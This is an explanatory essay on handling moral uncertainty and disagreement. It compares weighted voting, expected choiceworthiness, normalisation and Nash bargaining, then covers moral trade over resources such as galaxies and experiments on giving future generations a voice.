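A ranking doesn't show *how much* better one option is than another. Suppose each view gives its best option a score of 1, its middle option 0.5 and its worst 0. We multiply each score by the view's weight and add up the results for each option.

| Option | View 1 (40%) | View 2 (35%) | View 3 (25%) | Weighted sum |
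|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.425 |

B wins, and the cycle disappears. This method avoids Arrow's result because it uses more information than the rankings contain.

If the weights are probabilities, philosophers call the method maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the moral reasons to choose it if that theory is true. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) gives the example of a woman who could lie to avoid a moment of social awkwardness. She gives a probability of one third to Kant's ethics, on which telling the truth scores 10 and lying −100, and two thirds to utilitarianism, on which they score 1 and 2. Telling the truth has an expected score of 4 and lying −32, so by this method she should tell the truth even though she thinks lying is probably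 right. The method takes account of how much is at stake on each theory, which seems sensible, but it requires a common scale for the theories' scores.

### Comparing stakes across theories

If we now multiply all of view 1's scores by 1,000, A's weighted sum becomes about 400.1 and B's about 200.4, so A wins. View 1's supporters still rank the options in the same order and would accept the same gambles. The multiplier matters only when we compare view 1 with the other views. Any multiplier above 1.125 is enough to put A ahead.

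MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) answer in *Moral Uncertainty* that some theories share a universal scale of choiceworthiness, independent of any particular theory. Baker explains that view 1 and the version multiplied by 1,000 are then different theories, and you can be unsure which is true. Since they agree about every case and give the same reasons, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the multiplied version. In the galaxy example, A wins if the probability that the multiplied version is true is about one in 20,000. The method is therefore open to fanaticism, in which unlikely theories determine what we do because so much would be at stake if they were true.

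Infinite stakes cause an even worse problem. Someone might interpret an absolute ban on murder as making murder infinitely bad. If you give some probability to theories on which an act is infinitely good and some to theories on which it is infinitely bad, the act's expected choiceworthiness is undefined. Baker quotes MacAskill and his co-authors as saying that this problem "simply breaks" the method unless someone solves it.

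### Putting theories on the same scale

Another response is to stop trying to find the true stakes and instead rescale each theory's scores so that equally probable theories have equal influence. Range normalisation makes the gap between the best and worst options the same on every theory. The scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 already have this property, and the rescaling would cancel any multiplication of view 1's scores by 1,000.

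Variance normalisation makes each theory's scores equally spread out, taking into account the middle options as well as the extremes. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that this is the most plausible way to give every theory an equal say.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose that view 2's supporters come to think C is only barely better than A, so their scores are 1 for B, 0.01 for C and 0 for A. The range is unchanged, so B still beats A by 0.55 to 0.525. But view 2's scores are more spread out than the other views' scores, so variance normalisation shrinks them to about 87% of their size. B then falls to about 0.505, and A wins.

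Normalisation has larger effects when one theory puts a ceiling on value and another doesn't. Forethought lists several ways to compare such theories. One is to assume that they agree on how much some familiar difference matters, such as whether you stubbed your toe today. Another is to assume that they agree on how much better the best possible outcome is than one with no value.

To see how much this matters, suppose you are evenly divided between a linear view, on which *x* galaxies are worth *x*, and a bounded view, on which they are worth *x*/(1 + *x*). You can have one galaxy for certain or a 10% chance of 1,000 galaxies, the most anyone could reach. The linear view favours the gamble and the bounded view favours the single galaxy. If you assume they agree on the value of the first galaxy, the gamble wins by about 50 to 1. If you assume they agree on the total value of all 1,000 galaxies,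 the certain galaxy wins by 0.25 to 0.10.

Both range and variance normalisation also make the result depend on which options are available. If C becomes impossible, range normalisation gives 1 to each view's preferred option out of A and B, and 0 to the other. A then beats B by 0.65 to 0.35, although B won when C was available. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any normalisation that respects the Pareto principle can produce such effects, and can let people gain by lying about their scores, unless it makes one theory a dictator.

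An option that nobody would choose can change which option wins. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) imagines a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is divided between a theory on which all sentient animals count and one on which only humans do. He can fund cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism, the eradication of a disease, or migraine research that involves injecting rats with random chemicals.

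| Project | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Rat experiments | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah gives each theory 50% and uses range normalisation, disease eradication wins by 0.70 to 0.50 when the rat experiments aren't on the list. Adding them stretches the first theory's range from 10 points to 70, which shrinks the difference between the other projects on that theory, and cash transfers win by 0.93 to 0.91. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the normalisation only from options that no other option beats on every theory. That removes the rat experiments from the calculation, but not C in the galaxy example, because C is the best option on view 3.

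Baker's more basic complaint is that equal influence is often wrong. Suppose you are evenly divided between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the global poor and Dudeism, a joke religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that mainly teaches people to take it easy. What you do with your money matters enormously if Singer is right and hardly at all if Dudeism is. Surely you should mostly follow Singer, but normalisation gives Dudeism just as much influence. We want stakes to count when a theory is reasonably plausible but not when it is far-fetched, and Baker doubts that any version of expected choiceworthiness can achieve both.

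### What the delegates would agree to

Bargaining theory doesn't need a common scale. Suppose we can mix the options, either by dividing the galaxies or by holding a lottery. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the scores a mix gets on the three views, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ the scores they would get if the delegates failed to agree. The weighted version of John Nash's bargaining solution is the mix that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^0.40 × (u₂ − d₂)^0.35 × (u₃ − d₃)^0.25.

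Because the formula multiplies the gains, a mix that gives any view no gain has a product of zero. Multiplying view 1's scores by 1,000 does not change the result, because it makes every mix's product about 16 times as large.

If failure to agree gives every view zero, we can find the solution as follows.

1. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of A, B and C. View 1 gives the mix a score of *a* + *b*/2, view 2 gives it *b* + *c*/2, and view 3 gives it *c* + *a*/2.
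2. Each option gets 1 from one view, 0.5 from another and 0 from the third. So the three scores always add up to 1.5, whatever the mix.
3. When the total is fixed, the weighted product is largest if the views share it in proportion to their weights. The scores should therefore be 0.6, 0.525 and 0.375.
4. The only mix with these scores is about 38% A, 43% B and 18% C.

C gets less than view 3's 25% weight because view 3's delegates also get something they like from A.

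The result depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail.

| If the delegates don't agree | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every view gets zero | 38% | 43% | 18% |
| View 1 gets 0.3 and the others get zero | 57% | 41% | 1% |
| A lottery picks one view, by weight, to decide | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| B happens | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, view 1's delegates can hold out for more. In the last two rows, the scores already add up to 1.5 without an agreement, so no mix can help one view without hurting another, and the delegates keep the outcome they already have.

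When real people negotiate, there is often a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no such fact for theories in someone's head, so we have to choose a fallback. It could be the lowest score each theory gives to any option, a lottery like the one in the table, or doing nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no compelling reason to prefer one of these.

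A bad choice of what happens if bargaining breaks down can let an improbable theory decide the outcome. Suppose you have 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another. By the 99% theory's measure, the 1% theory's top option is 1 point worse than its own, and a breakdown is 200 points worse still. By the 1% theory's measure, a breakdown is no worse than the 99% theory's top option. The formula then selects the 1% theory's top option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism somewhat better than expected choiceworthiness does, but isn't immune to it.

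### One decision or many

The delegates' agreement also depends on how many decisions they consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on reducing extinction risk. She thinks utilitarianism and common-sense morality are equally likely to be right.

| Jenny's choice | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
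|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If she treats the two decisions separately, the Nash solution has her toss a coin for each, and the average score is 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision, the delegates can trade. The utilitarians get the money for extinction work, which matters more to them, and the others make sure that she doesn't kill anyone. The outcome then scores 9 on both theories.

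This suggests combining as many decisions as possible. But Newberry and Ord say that a parliament that settled every decision of your life at once would be too complicated to give practical guidance. A public parliament deciding about the whole future would have the same difficulty, because it would have to bargain now over problems nobody has thought of yet.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this dependence on how we divide up decisions as a serious defect. It doesn't arise for expected choiceworthiness if the theories agree that the issues are separate. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, and say the best argument against this conclusion is that bargaining is less fanatical.

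### Parliaments in software

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a tool that runs moral parliaments for people deciding how to give money away. Users choose the delegates and a method, and the tool divides a budget between up to 19 imaginary charities. Each worldview has settings for which creatures matter, how much future people count, and how much risk is acceptable.

The researchers based the delegates in one parliament on a 2019 survey of people in the effective altruism movement, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. About two-thirds of the seats went to forms of utilitarianism. The delegates then chose among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

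| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Follow the most popular view | Preventing catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Spread across several causes |
| Nash bargaining | Spread most widely |

The same delegates funded very different things depending on the method, and someone who is unsure which moral theory is right can be just as unsure which method to use. Facts about the projects also mattered a lot. In a parliament representing all the worldviews equally, increasing the scale of one project against existential risk tenfold turned it from a poor choice into a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting.

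The tool makes it easy to see which assumptions lead to which results, but the inputs are still guesses. The researchers spent many hours discussing the numbers and found it hard to agree on them. They also warn that scores may misrepresent people who ask whether an act is permissible rather than how much good it does.

Two recent papers on AI show how such software can go wrong. *Accounting for Context* (2026) studies ways of combining moral judgements that people make in simulated situations. It proves that many methods can violate even a weak form of the Pareto principle if they ignore the context of each judgement, and compares this to Simpson's paradox in statistics. Suppose everyone gives policy X 9 points in easy cases and 4 in hard ones, and gives policy Y 8 and 3. X scores higher in both kinds of case. But if 90% of the judgements of X are about hard cases and 90% of those of Y are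 about easy ones, X averages 4.5 and Y 7.5.

Developers could also use AI models as the delegates and let them debate. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that language models gave more utilitarian answers after deliberating in groups than alone, even when a group's members were identical. A parliament of AI delegates might therefore favour utilitarian options for reasons unrelated to how the seats are divided.

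### Who sets the weights?

In the galaxy example, if we move just two percentage points of weight from view 2 to view 1, A overtakes B in the weighted sum, by 0.545 to 0.54, and the decision about all the galaxies changes. The Nash bargain changes much less, to 42% A, 41% B and 16% C. Bargaining is therefore safer if we don't trust the weights, provided that we can mix the options.

One person can set the weights by asking how plausible she finds each view, though her answer will partly reflect her upbringing. She also has to decide which views to include. If she gives every view on her list equal weight, she can increase utilitarianism's influence just by listing two versions of it. If she instead follows only the theory she finds most plausible, dividing a view into versions can reduce its influence. Suppose she gives 10% to egoism and 9% to each of ten versions of utilitarianism. She would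 follow egoism, even though utilitarianism has 90% in total. Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids this problem because, out of 100 delegates, the 90 utilitarians can vote together.

The obvious way for a public to allocate seats is to count how many people hold each view. This treats citizens equally, but it gives no seats to animals or people not yet born, and no extra weight to people who have thought carefully. Experts could give careful thought more weight if they allocated the seats, but someone would have to choose the experts, and the people who lost influence would have little reason to accept the result. A public parliament is easier to defend as a fair way to live with disagreement than as a way to find out which view is true.

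### Can a compromise be worse than a good bet?

Suppose the scores in the galaxy example are comparable and exactly one view is correct. Option B has an expected score of 0.55, but there is a 25% chance that view 3 is right and B is worth nothing. The Nash mix has an expected score of about 0.52 and is worth at least 0.375 whichever view is right. Choosing the mix gives up a little expected score to avoid the risk of getting nothing, so someone who only wants the highest expected score should choose B.

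Some compromises are better than any bet. The delegates might think of option D, a varied civilisation designed so that nobody suffers. If all three views give it 0.8, it beats A, B and C in majority votes and has a higher weighted sum. But if D were a bland society that got only 0.3 from every view, all the delegates would prefer a lottery among their favourites, which gives them expected scores of 0.575, 0.475 and 0.45. On a fussy view, where only a narrow range of futures is near-best, most compromises may be worse than such a lottery.

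Newberry and Ord imagine two theories and two options, with each option excellent on a different theory and barely acceptable on the other. They think a moderately good compromise would be more appropriate than either option, and they criticise expected choiceworthiness because it has trouble recommending such compromises. Suppose the extreme options score (10, 1) and (1, 10) and the compromise scores (5, 5). Whatever weights or scales we use, at least one of the extremes has a higher expected score than the compromise.

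But a coin toss between the extremes gives each theory an expected score of 5.5, so the delegates on both sides should prefer it to the compromise. Nash bargaining also recommends the toss if the theories have equal weight and each would score 1 if the delegates failed to agree. To defend the compromise, we have to reject the Pareto principle for prospects, which Harsanyi used to derive a weighted sum.

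Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar case, in which James wants to split his donations between fighting poverty and helping animals because he is unsure how much animals matter. Nash bargaining seems to favour splitting, but it ranks giving the whole sum to one cause, chosen by a suitably weighted coin toss, as equally good. They doubt that people like James would be just as happy with the toss. They suggest that splitting is better only if the first pounds given to each cause do more good than later ones, in which case expected choiceworthiness can also recommend it.

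## Dividing resources and trading between moral views

A parliament has to make one decision for everyone. People who disagree about the objective could instead divide the resources, pursue their own ideals with their own shares, and trade when it benefits both sides. They would have to agree only on the division and the rules for trading.

### A deal between two friends

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty, but he eats meat because it is convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. Neither can persuade the other, so they make a deal. Paul gives up meat, and Victoria, who used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities, starts giving 1% of her income. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the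 inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost.

Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. It can work even between people who want opposite things. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher the same amount to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out, so both might prefer to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam. The trade can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective, Rebecca sees the two donations together as worth a net $500 to her cause. She should still accept if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

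A few people have tried this. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states swap votes with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones. Gore gained votes where they could change the result, and Nader lost none of the national share he needed for federal funding. Another site, Repledge, planned to cancel out donations to opposing parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law.

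Moral trade also requires more trust than an ordinary purchase. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, and that he wasn't about to become a vegetarian anyway. Receipts and penalties can help with the first problem, but no contract can establish what Paul would have done without the trade.

### Who gets which galaxies?

Forethought applies the same idea to space. Suppose most people would be content with a good society in the Milky Way, while a smaller group holds the total view. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the smaller group could take the other galaxies. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so the smaller group would lose very little by giving up one, and the majority has little use for the rest.

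*Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a numerical example of a similar bargain. Suppose the "homebodies" value all nearby resources at 100 and all distant ones at 1, and the "expanders" value them the other way round. If each group starts with half of each kind of resource, both score 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If they trade so that the homebodies own everything nearby and the expanders own everything distant, each group scores 100, which is 1 less than it would score by owning everything.

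The essay describes such an outcome as desirable but gives it only about a 5% chance. This is the product of four guesses: 75% that resources go to the people who value them most, 50% that both kinds of values have similar influence, 45% that they still favour different resources when the division happens, and 30% that the division lasts. MacAskill considers trade the most likely way to get close to the best possible future. He once thought that a future in which humanity survives would achieve, on average, less than 1% of the possible value. He now estimates 5% to 10%, partly because of trade.

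### When trade helps most

Some people value each extra galaxy less than the one before. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that a very rich society can nearly satisfy such people with a small share of its resources. They imagine a planner who cares mostly about giving people cheap meat and very slightly about animals. She allows factory farming while her country is poor, but any concern for animals, however slight, is enough to make her discourage it once the country is rich enough.

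People can also trade if they value different places, times or risks. Someone who wants to help people alive today might give up a great deal of later wealth for a little now. Or suppose Ana has a claim to ten distant galaxies, but there is a 50% chance that aliens have already settled all of them. Ben owns three galaxies that are certainly empty. If they swap, Ben has five galaxies on average instead of three, which is better for him if he values galaxies linearly. If Ana values *x* galaxies at *x*/(1 + *x*), the expected value of her share rises from 0.45 to 0.75.

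Some groups may not need to divide resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. Suppose each group has 50 galaxies and considers a galaxy devoted to the hybrid 90% as good as one devoted to its own ideal. If they devote all 100 galaxies to the hybrid, each group gets the equivalent of 90 galaxies devoted to its own ideal, instead of 50.

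### Why two linear views gain little

Now suppose Ana wants as many temples as possible to one god, and Ben wants as many as possible to another. Each has 50 galaxies, and neither values the other's temples. Every galaxy Ana gains is one that Ben loses, so no division can make both better off.

Ana and Ben could both gain only from a hybrid that is quite good by both their standards. If it is worth a fraction *a* of Ana's ideal and *b* of Ben's, *a* + *b* must be more than 1. If both fractions were 0.3, they would be worse off than if they kept their own galaxies. Forethought expects low fractions when each view's ideal is very specific. Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile, so Ana might find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with Ben.

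Even a perfect hybrid would only double what two equally powerful groups get. To gain a hundredfold, 100 groups would need to find something that nearly satisfies all of them.

If the correct moral view is linear, much depends on how much its supporters own before they trade. They may be competing with many people who have other limitless wants, such as collecting galaxies. Forethought guesses that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic in the relevant way, such people will make up about one in 100 of those with linear preferences. If they get a proportional share and gain little from trade, they will achieve only about 1% of what they think is possible.

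### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes an important exception. In one example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill either with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. Each owner values a galaxy of her own copies at 1,000 and a galaxy of happy civilisations at 1.

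If the owners act alone, they all choose copies and score 1,000 each, whereas if they all choose happy civilisations, each scores 1,000,000. Everyone gains from cooperating, even though their preferences are linear and quite selfish, because each owner gives up her preferred use of one galaxy and gets a million galaxies used in a way she values somewhat.

An owner who breaks the agreement does even better, though. If she keeps her copies while the others switch, she scores 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes, and Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts could easily replace them. But taxing people to pay for a common project abandons part of the original idea of letting each group do as it likes with its own share.

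The gains also depend on how many people own the galaxies. With only 500 owners, switching would give each of them 500 instead of 1,000, so they would all keep their copies. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, under a government that can tax people to fund what they vote for.

The conclusion is less secure if people's preferences aren't linear. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to charity, however much good each pound does. If future people do the same, they won't contribute more under an agreement that multiplies the effect of their contributions. People could also agree to fund something worthless or bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

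### How threats could destroy the gains

In an ordinary trade, either side can refuse and be no worse off than if they had never met, but this isn't true of threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless he gives her some of his galaxies. Whether or not he does, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

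Even a few carried-out threats can do enormous damage. MacAskill supposes that 1% of all resources go into carrying out the worst possible threats. If good and bad uses of resources count equally, the future's value falls from 1 to 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bad uses count 100 times as much, it falls to 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than an empty universe. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with good values may lose most of their resources to extortion, because they are less willing to make threats.

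Laws against blackmail help today, but it is hard to say exactly what they should forbid. Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if his sadness distresses her. A group that plans to build something its neighbours hate may be trying to extort them, or it may want the thing for its own sake.

Moral trade already has a milder version of this problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord replies that if such offers made things worse overall, people would stop making them. That is reassuring about offers but not about threats, because the victim can't choose whether someone makes a threat.

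### Which moral views would trade satisfy?

Forethought considers whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future (at least half as good as the best feasible one) if a given moral view were correct. The middle column of the table is for the case where people spend a small but meaningful share of resources carrying out threats.

| Correct view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
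| Value has a ceiling; goods and bads scored jointly; bads don't count much more | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bads count much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling; goods and bads scored separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear; bads don't count much more | Unlikely, unless its ideal fits well with other people's | The same |
| Linear; bads count much more | Unlikely | Unlikely |

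In the first row, supporters of the correct view need only a modest surplus of good over bad, which a small share of the universe can provide. In the third row, a large civilisation would probably reach the ceiling for goods, but it could also reach the floor for bads if even a few threats were carried out. The total would then be zero at best if the floor is as far from zero as the ceiling, and probably negative if there is no floor.

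Forethought may be too optimistic about the third row when there are no threats. If a single miserable star system among 10²² happy ones can ruin the future, someone could ruin it without threatening anybody, by running a cruel farm for profit. Supporters of the correct view could pay such owners to stop, but they would need to reach every one of them, and the last few could demand a very high price.

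Since nobody knows which view is correct, Forethought recommends giving at least a small share of resources to people who are easy to satisfy, because this takes so little from everyone else. It also thinks preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice.

### Starting shares and the power to forbid

The homebodies and expanders did well partly because they started as equals. Suppose instead that the homebodies own 99% of everything. Without a deal, they score 99.99 and the expanders score 1.01. If the homebodies traded all their distant galaxies for the rest of the nearby resources, they would still gain slightly, scoring 100. But they can hold out for more. The Nash bargaining formula, with equal weights, gives the homebodies about 100.5 and the expanders about 51. The expanders gain a great deal from this deal, but about half the distant galaxies go to the homebodies, who place little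 value on them.

This calculation doesn't depend on who is right about ethics. People could inherit or seize a large starting share, and trade would then build on that advantage. One answer is to agree on shares before anyone knows who will be powerful. Bostrom and colleagues note that most people would rather have secure control over their own life than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives, so they have a reason to accept such an agreement. People who already expect to be powerful have less reason to accept it.

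If very few people hold power, the correct moral view may not be represented. Suppose one person in 1,000 would come to hold it. The chance that a random group of ten includes such a person is about 1%, compared with over 99.99% for a group of 10,000. Powerful people aren't a random sample, but a larger group would usually still contain more moral views.

A wide distribution of power isn't enough if the majority can forbid what a minority values most. MacAskill compares this to today's bans on MDMA and psychedelics, which a hedonist might regard as bans on some of the best experiences available. A future majority might similarly outlaw minds designed for extreme bliss, even in galaxies that nobody else wants.

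A bargain could be much easier to reach early. People whose ordinary wants are still unmet might give up distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life, but once they are rich, they may want the galaxies as well. However, an early bargain also commits people before they have had time to reflect. If those who gave up the galaxies later decide that the total view is correct, they will have traded away most of what they have come to care about.

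AI could remove some practical obstacles. Forethought suggests superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable and search for deals that people would never notice. Unbreakable contracts would help people keep their promises, but AI might not reveal what they would have done without a deal. The homebodies could still pretend to want distant galaxies to charge more for them.

### Should some acts be forbidden everywhere?

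Many people think slavery and torture are wrong wherever they happen. They would object to a treaty that let a group keep slaves in its own galaxy, even if everyone who signed it got what they wanted. Ord accepts that a trade can be worse by the standards of people who took no part in it, though he expects many trades to please outsiders too.

We already forbid or dispute some voluntary exchanges. Elias, Lacetera and Macis, in *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, discuss payment for organs and surrogate pregnancy, where worries about dignity, exploitation and inequality conflict with gains in welfare. A slave galaxy is a much clearer case for prohibition, because the slaves never agreed to the exchange.

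Trade may protect more victims than refusing to trade would. If nobody can force the slave owners to stop, paying them to free their slaves is better than leaving them enslaved. Ord also points out that a trader needn't do anything she considers wrong, and that societies already give people selfish reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison. Still, paying someone to free his slaves seems to imply that he was entitled to keep them.

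A better arrangement might be to ban the worst acts everywhere and let people trade over the rest. But a government strong enough to stop torture in every galaxy could also stop a minority from creating blissful minds. We could limit its powers to acts that have victims, though people who disagree about which beings can suffer will also disagree about which acts have victims.

Some conflicts concern a single place. A reader of *Stratified Utopia* imagines one person who thinks nature is full of horrible suffering and another who thinks living in a wholly managed environment would be torture. The author replies that people who care that much about wild animals usually care even more about what happens across the universe, so they might leave Earth alone in return for influence elsewhere. But he accepts that sacred sites are harder to divide, since some people would mourn if the Third Temple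 were never built on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

### Those who can't bargain

Animals, unborn people and perhaps digital minds have nothing to trade, so they depend on others to spend resources on their behalf. Forethought thinks this could work well if helping them is cheap. Even if most people care little about digital minds, a minority who do care could pay the owners of those minds to treat them better.

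How much this achieves depends on how rich the minority is. Suppose treating all digital minds decently would cost their owners 1% of the world's resources. Advocates who control 2% could pay for all of it with half of what they have, but those who control 0.1% could protect only a tenth of the minds even if they spent everything. Paying the owners could encourage them to create more minds and treat them badly, in the hope of further payments.

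Protecting these beings by law before anyone starts trading would avoid both problems, because their advocates wouldn't have to trade for decent treatment. But people who already have power would write the law, and some of them may own the minds it is meant to protect.

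## Giving future generations a voice in decisions today

People who haven't been born can't vote on or bargain over the future, although a long-term objective affects them more than anyone alive today. Researchers have tested several procedures that might make up for this, and Wales and the United Nations have adopted their own measures.

### A pool that passes from group to group

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the intergenerational goods game. Five people share a pool of 100 units worth real money, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next five people; otherwise, every later group gets nothing. After each group, there is an 80% chance that another will follow, which works like a discount rate based on the risk of extinction.

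The game lasts five groups on average, so groups that always take 50 units collect an average of 250 in total. If the first group takes everything, the total is only 100. But nobody gains money by holding back, because all the benefits go to later groups.

The players were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were paid 50 cents and could earn up to a dollar more. Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools under each set of rules. They recruited 480 people for the version with free individual choice and 370 for the version with voting. Both counts include people who arrived to find an empty pool.

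When people chose freely, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, only four of the 20 pools survived the first group, and none was still full for a fourth group. In the voting version, each person proposed an amount and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

A simplified calculation shows why voting helped. Suppose cooperative people want exactly 10 units each and everyone else wants 20. Without a vote, one greedy person is enough to empty the pool, so it survives only if all five people cooperate. If each has a 68% chance of cooperating, that happens 15% of the time. With a vote, three cooperative people are enough, and the pool survives 81% of the time. Voting also raised the share of people who cooperated to 88%, which brings the pool's chance of survival to 99%. Hauser and colleagues think cooperation rose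 because many people are willing to make a sacrifice only if others do too, and a binding vote guarantees that they will.

The vote has to bind everyone. In another version of the game, three people followed the median of their own proposals while the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' actual choices, 1.5% of pools lasted for 15 groups under this rule, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. Hauser and colleagues compare the weaker rule to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that bound only some countries.

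The success of voting also depends on most people caring about later groups. Five selfish voters would each propose 20 units and empty the pool immediately. If only 40% of people were cooperative, the simplified calculation would give the pool a 32% chance of surviving each group, even with a binding vote. The game is also easier than most political decisions because people vote on a single amount. Each voter presumably prefers amounts closer to her own ideal, so majority preferences don't form a cycle as they did over the distant galaxies.

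### Do people distrust the future or each other?

Later studies have supported the result. FORRT's replication database entry, *Cooperating with the future*, lists one attempt to repeat the study, in 2018, which succeeded. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) had 415 people play a harder version, in which the pool refilled only if a group took 40 units or less. Groups kept the pool going 17% of the time without a vote and 88% of the time with one. Some players knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50 units, much as we don't know exactly where a climate tipping point lies. Their groups kept the pool going 23% of the time without a vote and 85% with one.

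Balmford and colleagues also separated the two ways voting helps. They took the choices people had made without a vote and calculated what would have happened if the median choice had applied to everyone. The table gives the share of simulated groups that left a full pool.

| | Known limit | Uncertain limit |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 19% | 8% |
| The same choices, but everyone gets the median | 33% | 56% |
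| Real vote | 90% | 78% |

When people knew the limit, most of the improvement came from them choosing differently because there would be a vote, but when they didn't know it, most of it came from overruling the greediest people.

If a binding vote changes people's choices this much, perhaps they care about the future but don't trust one another. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026), in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, tested this by letting some people decide alone. A single person could take up to 60 units, and the pool refilled if she took 30 or less. In the other version, three people could take up to 20 each, and the pool refilled if they took 30 or less in total. Almost everyone who decided alone left enough for the next person (98% in the first generation), but only 70% of those deciding in threes kept to an equal share of 10 units or less. If they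 chose independently, all three would do so only about a third of the time. The pool refilled somewhat more often than that, because some people took much less than their share and made up for others.

The problem in this game was therefore mostly between people of the same generation. Another remedy, letting people punish members of their own group, was only partly successful in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020).

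If distrust is the main obstacle, making people feel more for their descendants may not achieve much. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future. Some of the letters appeared to come from the parent's own child. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity. Experiments that measure only feelings or opinions may therefore not show whether people will act differently.

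### Asking someone to speak for the future

Another approach is to give future people a representative in the discussion. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo had this idea in 2012, after someone at a dinner in Massachusetts pointed out that his method for solving social dilemmas left out future people. According to the *Future Design Research Center (FDRC)* page of KUAS, a Japanese university, another guest told him that the Iroquois considered important decisions from the standpoint of people seven generations later. Saijo's approach became known as Future Design.

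Saijo and his colleagues tested it in 2014 with 180 students at Kochi University of Technology. Groups of three had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money.

- **Option A** paid the first group 3,600 yen but reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group.
- **Option B** paid the first group 2,700 yen and left the next group's options unchanged.

If five groups in a row chose A, they would get 9,000 yen in total, and the last group would get nothing. If they all chose B, they would get 13,500 yen. In some sessions, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, though that member's pay still depended on what the present group received.

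Groups with a representative chose B more often (21 of 35, or 60%) than groups without one (7 of 25, or 28%). The representatives seem to have persuaded others as well as adding their own votes, because 54% of the other members in their groups ended up favouring B, compared with 28% of people in groups without a representative. The effect appeared mainly in groups where at least one member had scored as less generous on a separate test.

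The effect may be smaller elsewhere, for two reasons. Telling a student to speak for later groups is a strong hint about which answer the professors want. The students could also see members of later groups in the waiting room, whereas we will never meet people born 500 years from now.

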